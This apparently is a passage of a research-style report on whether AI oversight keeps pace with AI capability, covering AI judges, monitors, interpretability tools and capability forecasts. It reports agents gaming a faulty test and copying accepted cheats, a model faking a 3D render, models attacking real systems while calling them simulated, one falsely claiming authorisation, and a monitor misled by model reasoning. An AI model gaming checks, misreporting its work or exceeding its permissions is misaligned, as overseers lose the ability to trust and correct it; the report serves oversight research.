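2. Supervising AI is largely open-ended and value-laden, so it is expensive to check whether a supervisor has done it well.
3. AI's power to act may therefore outrun its power to help people supervise it.
4. People cannot review everything AI does themselves.
5. Oversight may therefore weaken as automation grows.

AI supervisors could improve every year, but oversight would still weaken if the difficulty of judging the work grew faster than their ability to judge it.

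### How much of supervision is hard to check

AI is most advanced in software, and METR found that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. Both support the claim that AI improves fastest on work that can be checked automatically. But skills learned on such work might spread to other tasks, which would then lag only slightly behind. For example, models already write well, though no automatic test can score an essay.

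In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) reply that writing is a favourable case. People recognise good writing when they see it, so their ratings are a reliable guide for training. On some other tasks, people's judgement is systematically wrong, and training on their ratings teaches a model to produce work that only looks right. Bowkis and colleagues think many of the judgements needed to establish that an AI system is safe are subject to this kind of error.

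Software can easily handle some supervision, such as detecting when an agent connects to the internet and cutting it off. Deciding how much risk to accept is harder. When Anthropic trained Claude Mythos 5, it had to choose between two versions of the model. It trained one partly on impossible tasks, rewarding the model only for accepting failure. It trained the other without those tasks and penalised unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on safety tests, though within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable.

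Anthropic chose the second version and now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake. Better tests might have revealed more of the risk, but someone would still have had to decide how much risk to accept for the extra convenience.

So not all supervision is open-ended, but a company can automate only the checks it has thought of. Before 2026, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. In 2026, Mythos 5 encountered one and attacked real systems.

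### An AI judge that accepted too much

The best measurement of AI as a supervisor comes from the Remote Labor Index, where paid evaluators decide whether a client would accept each piece of work. Because this is slow and expensive, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, a leading agent that opened the AI's work and the professional's in real applications, inspected both and decided whether the AI's was acceptable.

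The Center first calibrated the judge on four older systems: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. It adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about as much of their work as people did. Then it tried the judge on two newer models.

| Whose work | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
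| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

On 240 projects, people accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's results, while the judge would have accepted about 43. People had rejected at least 28 of those 43, so if a client had paid for all the work the judge accepted, about two-thirds of it would have been unusable.

The judge still ranked the models almost as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings, where 1 would be a perfect match. It could therefore help a developer see whether a new model is better than the last one, but it could not help a homeowner decide whether a floor plan is ready for the builder.

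The Center attributes the failure to the skills that judging requires. To assess a 3D project, a judge has to open it in the right program, operate that program and look for what a client would notice. Today's agents are weakest at these skills, so the judge had the same limitations as the workers. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. A judge has to inspect the 3D model to discover the fake.

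The calibration probably hid the problem. If the older systems' work was often visibly bad, a judge that relied on appearances could reject nearly all of it and seem accurate. Newer systems' work looks better even when a client couldn't use it. Moving the threshold would not have helped much, because at every reasonable setting the judge accepted roughly two and a half to three times as much work as it should have.

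The human verdicts are not perfect either. Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed more than 94% of the time, but the best agent at that stage passed only 2.5% of projects. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Some of the judge's extra acceptances may therefore have been reasonable, although a client who ordered a 3D model would object to a fake picture of one.

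### Criticising is easier than accepting

Some tasks, such as solving a Sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. If that is true of most of what AI does, supervisors could oversee AI systems much more capable than they are, and supervision could keep pace as those systems improve.

The Center's July tests offer some support. Having a second agent criticise each freelance project improved the results, although the AI judge was unreliable. The difference is that a critic is useful even if it finds only some of the faults, while a judge has to notice whether any serious fault remains. If a floor plan has six mistakes and the critic finds four, the corrected plan is much better, but the builder still can't use it.

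An AI can judge very well when a fault is easy to see. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass that test. An agent cheated if it made its program return the wrong answer, and was honest if it submitted correct code anyway or reported the faulty test.

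In one experiment, an AI reviewer read 172 programs that cheated and approved only one. This reviewer only had to compare each short program with a written rule, whereas the Center's judge had to navigate a 3D model. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast fits the prediction from the five-step argument that AI supervises well where the supervision itself is easy to check.

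### Catching a cheat without stopping it

The reviewer's good judgement did not stop the cheating. Nearly all the cheating programs were labelled as rejected, but they stayed in a record that other agents could open. After seeing one, 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated on the same problem. In another of Vaid's experiments, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

Cheating spread much further when the record labelled it as accepted. In teams that shared their work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

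Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. The label experiments support this, because agents copied the same code far more often when it was recorded as having passed. One sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests was enough to prompt cheating in 30 of 68 agents that worked alone and had no cheat to copy. But agents also copied rejected cheats, perhaps because these were the only examples of code that passed the faulty test.

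Warnings worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of its teammates went on to cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning when the cheat was already recorded as accepted.

Cheating does not always spread between AI agents. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, all of them involved programming, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

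The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes another case, from outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The foundation cautions that it is unclear how much the suggestions influenced the agents that used them, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

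This is evidence that whether agents follow a rule depends on what they see other agents get away with. It doesn't show that they weigh values badly, since the rule was explicit and agents working alone mostly followed it. A company that tests each agent separately would miss this influence, and a company that catches an agent cheating still has to keep it away from the others.

### When a model explains the evidence away

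A model may also judge evidence well in general but badly in the middle of a task. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's system. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

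During a test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that most programmers use to install Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model described the internet as a simulation throughout the test. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, and they judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the test, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

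So the model could recognise a real system, but rarely did so while it had a task to finish. When Anthropic replayed the test and reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that it had none, but it almost never raised that question itself.

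Anthropic's staff also misread the incidents at first. In July, the company said its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

An AI monitor that reads records of a model's work afterwards was also misled. It looks mainly for sabotage, though Anthropic also expects it to catch unusually reckless actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A doctor who diagnoses a patient before seeing the AI's opinion likewise makes that judgment without being influenced by the AI.

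But hiding the reasoning is not a general solution. In another incident, an unreleased research model eventually noticed that it was attacking a real company and wrote this down. Without that remark, the monitor would probably have missed the attack.

The incidents are poor evidence about how often AI misjudges its situation in ordinary work. They involved seven test runs in which the models had instructions to hack something and lacked their usual safeguards. Newer models also do better. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they described their surroundings as fake, which was true in the simulation.

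Anthropic also found that training a model on a wider range of tasks that teach it when to stop made its reasoning less biased. That weakens the argument that judgement must lag, because developers can train at least some of it once they know what to look for.

### More records than people can read

After the first incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to spend one minute on each flagged record, and about 4,000 years to do the same for all 481 million. A minute is also far too short to review a test run that lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

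People don't have to read everything an AI produces to learn how often it makes mistakes. A tax firm, for example, can check one return in fifty. But a sample can easily miss rare faults, as with Utah's first 100 patients. If each of the seven runs left one record, a random sample of a million records would have had only about a 1.4% chance of including any of the seven.

Anthropic could search for these runs because reaching the internet leaves traces that software can recognise. A supervisor who wants to find every case in which an agent gave a client subtly bad advice has nothing so simple to search for. Even so, Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,000 records and relied on an AI agent to find those records, missed the set that contained the fourth incident. The company also used AI graders to analyse the incidents, and its staff could not check all of the graders' verdicts by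 hand.

People therefore depend on AI to choose what they read. They can still test it, for example by planting known incidents among the records, but the test's usefulness depends on how well they guess what might go wrong.

### Monitors that read internal activity

Supervisors mostly rely on what a model does and writes, but written reasoning may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

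Interpretability researchers try to solve this by examining the numbers inside a model as it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns these numbers into text. One copy of the model describes a set of the numbers in words, and another copy reconstructs the numbers from the description. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate.

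A description therefore has to carry information about the numbers, but the training does not directly reward it for being true. Descriptions can still be useful. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model had identified the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

Anthropic used the same tool in its September assessment. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, because the tool sometimes produces false descriptions. The descriptions can also be ambiguous. One read that the model was "building a justification for continuing", which might reveal a hidden motive or merely summarise the argument the model was writing.

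In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

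Interpretability tools are better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden fault, and an inspection finds such faults 40% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to about 6%.

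Lindsey's statement is about how well people can read a model, not how good the model's judgment is. Even if people could read a model perfectly, they would still have some supervising to do. If a monitor had established that Opus 4.7 sincerely thought it had permission, someone would still have had to decide whether that assumption was reasonable and what the model should do next time.

### Why AI-done alignment research is hard to check

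The argument matters most for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. One plan is to have each generation of AI do much of the research needed to show that the next is safe. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not secretly pursuing its own aims. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research were not trying to sabotage it.

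Researchers can't safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the powerful model.

Many pieces of evidence can also share a flaw. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each would have a 20% chance of reaching that conclusion about a dangerous model. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would wrongly clear a dangerous model would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that it is false and misleads them all, the chance is at least 5%. An assessment that treated the papers as independent would then be far too confident, even if each paper were carefully done.

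Human researchers share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI's errors may be harder to catch:

- Training on people's approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to read carefully.
- Some mistakes are unlike human ones. An AI might name a file "scheming_test", which would reveal to the model under study that it was being tested.
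- Later work may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

In most fields, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an "aether", and abandoned the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. In alignment research, people might discover the error only after releasing a dangerous model.

Some alignment research is much easier to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one known problem at a time, such as deception or sycophancy. Benchmarks chosen in advance determined whether each fix worked, so the result did not depend on anyone's opinion. This is a real contribution, and it fits the view that AI does best where results are easy to check. Someone still has to judge whether a model that scores well on a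 deception benchmark will be honest in other situations.

Researchers also hope to split hard judgements into easier ones. In AI debate, for example, two agents argue about a claim until a person can settle it by ruling on one crucial point. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but some of the smaller questions would still be hard to judge, and existing methods don't deal well with pieces of evidence that share a flaw.

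They argue their case without measurements that compare undetected errors in AI and human alignment research, but they suggest ways to collect such data. Non-experts could use AI to assess work that experts already know how to judge, or to repeat finished research whose outcome the AI has never seen. If the non-experts reached the right conclusions, that would be a good reason to trust AI with more of the work.

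### How long people keep their leverage

Oversight might remain strong even if AI became much better at doing work than at supervising it. The weakness at open-ended work that makes AI a poor supervisor would also leave it dependent on people to choose its goals, and a company can refuse to give an agent another project, cut its budget or switch it off.

People still choose the goals and hold the off-switch, which is a good reply to the idea that automation automatically removes human control. But choosing a goal does not give people control over how an agent pursues it. Anthropic found that its models never stopped working on the exercises people had given them, and did the damage while trying to complete them. A manager also has to know that something is wrong before using the off-switch, and may have only another AI's report to go on. People also keep this leverage only while AI remains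 poor at choosing goals.

People can also use their leverage early by automating work only as fast as they can check the results. The Center for AI Safety did this on a small scale when it decided to keep paying people to grade the Remote Labor Index. Competition would make the same decision harder for a company that sells floor plans.

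## Whether the remaining weaknesses are temporary

How long people keep this leverage depends on why AI is still weak at some kinds of work. Next year's model may complete tasks that agents now fail because they use a mouse badly, but a better model won't remove a legal requirement that a person make the decision.

### Five explanations for what remains hard

Suppose an agent writes and publishes a company's monthly newsletter, and the editor has to redo most of it. At least five explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

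| Explanation | What it predicts | What would remove the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No cheap training signal | The agent writes worse than it codes, even with good information and tools | A reliable way to grade writing, or skills that carry over from checkable work |
| Missing workplace context | Drafts improve sharply once the agent can read old issues and the editor's emails | Access to the company's records |
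| No lasting memory or learning on the job | The tenth issue needs as many corrections as the first | Models that learn from each correction |
| Weak visual and computer skills | The text is good, but pictures and footnotes end up in the wrong place | Better control of ordinary software |
| People's wishes or the law | A person keeps the work even when the agent's version is just as good | A change in what people want or the law requires |

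AI's lead in software supports the training-signal explanation, but money may also play a part. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, notes that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Total pay is roughly nine times as high in software. If AI companies have neglected writing because it pays less, AI writing could catch up with more work, but that work will help less if they can't tell good writing from bad reliably enough to train on.

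Missing context explains some failures, but not all. Ho thinks Claude wrote a poor article partly because it knew too little about his preferences. In the tax test by Finley and colleagues, however, Astra had all the records it needed to warn Anna about her deadline but didn't mention it.

The best evidence on whether models learn from their mistakes comes from Epoch AI, which had them play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. As of July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, they showed no improvement over 30 games and scored far below expert players. In September, early testers at the newsletter Latent.Space found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens of work in a single thread. This suggests better memory but not necessarily better learning, because an agent could remember every correction to nine newsletters and still make the same kind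 of mistake in the tenth.

AI is quickly getting better at using computers. In early 2026, Ho cited a METR finding that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for METR's main set, so a five-hour horizon on the main set would correspond to three to eight minutes on visual tasks. Both horizons were doubling about twice a year. At that rate, visual tasks lag by about three years.

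Clark reports in *Import AI 464* that top scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from about 30% in July 2025 to about 75% in June 2026. Tasks in its successor, OSWorld 2.0, take a person a median of 1.6 hours instead of two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of these tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. If that score includes partial credit, as seems likely from its size, it should be compared with Opus's 54.8%.

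Agents had the most trouble on the test when they had to keep track of many items, resolve conflicting information or adapt to new requirements. These tasks would be hard even with perfect control of the mouse.

The last explanation concerns law and people's preferences rather than AI's abilities. When Utah let Nolla's software issue prescriptions, the software's ability to treat acne did not change, and it would not change if a legislature withdrew that permission. Likewise, a reader who wants a letter written by a person may still want one even after failing to tell it from one written by AI. Capability can affect these limits indirectly, since a good safety record may persuade regulators or patients, but benchmark scores can't be used to predict when that will happen.

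### Ho's attempt to automate his own job

In February 2026, Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each of three tasks from his work. Two were writing the article he decided to rewrite from scratch and transferring a finished article to two websites. For the third, Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation, which has more than 40 parameters. It had the research paper, the original website and a description of the graphs.

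Claude Code quickly produced a working site. But many of the site's predictions, including those for world economic growth, were far from the real model's, and Claude Code left out a feature for comparing scenarios. Ho then forecast when AI would do each task well enough for him to use the result.

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | When the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE website | 10% | Late 2027 |
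| Write an article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Transfer an article to both websites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho finds writing an article easier than building the website, but he expected AI to take about a year longer to master the article. He relates this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for AI, and vice versa. He also had better evidence for his website forecast. METR's time horizons stood at about six hours and were doubling twice a year, which implied about 24 hours by December. The website would take a person several days, so success by then was possible but unlikely. Ho knew of no similar trend for articles and relied on intuition.

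It is too early to judge these forecasts. Epoch's larger test includes short research reports and interactive data tools, and in November Hong found that no model met the standard for employees. That result fits Ho's low probabilities, but it would also fit higher ones. If AI had an independent 30% chance of succeeding at each of the three tasks, it would still fail all three about a third of the time.

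Ho doesn't expect to lose his job as soon as AI can do all three. His example is Epoch's podcast, which staff mostly prepare for by writing questions. If Claude wrote better ones, the hosts' most valuable skill would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. Ho concludes that people who reduce a job to one task, and forecast when AI will do that task, will usually predict automation too early.

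### The case that the gap closes soon

The strongest evidence that the remaining weaknesses will soon be fixed is the speed of recent gains. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in nine months. In six months, according to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at basic difficulty. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 on Epoch's index of general ability, which is above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 11, 2026).

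Epoch dropped its chart task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow. Dropping solved tasks makes progress easy to overlook, because the list of what AI can't do shows only failures even as it gets shorter.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives the most ambitious version of this case. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, had long argued that AI's inability to learn on the job would limit its usefulness. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

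Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best. A company mostly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and it can measure both without a new theory. AI that is good only at well-defined problems could therefore produce much better AI.

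Researchers could use checks that are easy to run to find a method that lets models learn from an editor's comments, as a new employee does. Nobody would then need an easy way to grade newsletters. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that today's models are narrow and can "solve Millennium Prize problems" but can't edit Patel's videos. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there is between GPT-3 and GPT-6, or about six years' worth.

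Cindy Wu objects that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't cheat. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. The reply is reasonable, but a measure only shows whether a method works. Researchers can have a measure of learning long before they have a solution, as models' failure to improve at Earthborne Rangers shows. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence that it can't, although this is weak evidence about the models of 2028.

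Other prominent forecasters expect a short wait. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance in November that "Minimal AGI" will arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg has used this term for AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, a lower standard than matching the best experts. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, expects AI to reach human-level ability across a broad range of thinking within two to three years.

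### The case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel (2026) interviewed them together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself very quickly with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data.

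Suppose a company takes six months to double the efficiency of its AI methods. The improved AI then works on the next doubling, which is harder because the easiest ideas are gone. If each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 19 months and make the methods roughly a thousand times as efficient. If each takes 30% longer instead, ten doublings take about 21 years. Erdil thinks current evidence is too weak to justify high confidence that each doubling will take less time than the last.

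The forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | 65% |
| Hassabis | Broad human-level ability | Within two to three years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% |
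| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Legg and Erdil could both be right, because AI might reach a typical person's level in 2027 and still need many years to take over all human work. Erdil also expects rapid progress in the meantime, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store by next year. Legg, Hassabis and Erdil all work at the same company and still disagree, despite having access to its unreleased work.

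A second reason to expect a longer wait is that AI hardly ever succeeds at some tasks, such as transcribing music. Average scores can rise a lot while scores on these tasks stay near zero, and a job that includes even one of them still needs a person. Work that looks good can also fail. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the Center for AI Safety judged its crude, rounded prongs unprofessional. Still, scores near zero can rise. OpenAI's success rate on newly discovered software flaws went from 5.5% to 39% between two models released in the same year.

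The last errors may also take the longest to remove. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI output on over 3,000 text-based tasks. The raters had done that kind of work themselves. An output counted as a success if a manager would accept it, unedited, as at least minimally sufficient. On tasks that take people three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

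Mertens and colleagues expect average success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029 if the trend continues, with near-perfect results several years later. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.4 to 3.2 years. A failure rate of 35% in late 2025 that halved every 2.8 years would fall to 10% in late 2030, 5% in 2033 and 1% in about 2040.

That last date matches Erdil's median only by coincidence, and it comes from extrapolating 15 months of data over 14 years. The newest models in the study date from 2025. Mertens and colleagues consider their projection fast because progress could slow down, but Patel would consider it slow because AI could speed up its own development.

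How much the remaining errors matter depends on their consequences. At a 5% failure rate, a company that publishes 50 newsletters a year would send out two or three bad ones. Ho felt this risk when ChatGPT's agent moved the cursor over the "publish" button while the article still had garbled footnotes. More than ten thousand subscribers would have received it. The simplest solution is to let the agent prepare the article and have a person press the button. Rare errors may therefore delay full automation by years without slowing partial automation much.

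### Extending the Remote Labor Index

It is tempting to settle the question by extending a trend. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. If *m* is the number of months since October 2025, a straight line through both results is

score = 2.5 + 1.48*m*

and a curve that doubles at a constant rate is

score = 2.5 × 2^(*m*/3.38)

The line rises by about 1.5 percentage points a month, while the curve doubles every 3.4 months. They have the same values on both dates and then diverge quickly.

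| Date | Straight line | Constant doubling |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 20% | 29% |
| January 2027 | 25% | 54% |
| April 2027 | 29% | 100% |
| July 2027 | 34% | 185% |

By July 2027, the two forecasts are about 150 percentage points apart. The constant-doubling forecast is impossible by then, because AI can't complete more than 100% of the projects, so the doubling has to stop by April 2027 at the latest. An S-shaped curve starts off much like constant doubling but levels off below 100%. Fitted to the same two results, it gives about 73% for July 2027.

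The best score in February 2026 was about 4%, below both the 8.4% predicted by the line and the 5.7% predicted by the doubling curve. Progress was slower than either at first and faster afterwards, so this score doesn't settle which shape is right. Part of the later rise came from the longer time limits, better software and larger budgets in the July tests, which the Center for AI Safety can't keep increasing at the same rate. The starting score is also uncertain because it represents only six projects. If it had represented nine, the doubling time would be 4.3 months instead of 3.4.

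Future progress also depends on why agents fail. If most failures come from clumsy use of design software, the score could rise steeply as agents' computer skills improve, then stall at projects that require an ear for music. If each project has its own difficulties, progress could be steadier. Two scores aren't enough to tell which is the case.

Neither forecast is evidence about work outside the index. According to Scale Labs, the projects come from 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork. The index leaves out tutoring and other work with clients, so even a score of 100% would not show whether a bored student will do the exercises an AI tutor sets. It also leaves out work whose results take a long time to appear, because such work is hard to test. The same delay makes it hard to use for training, so AI may improve at it more slowly than at the freelance projects, or faster if Patel is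 right about new learning methods.
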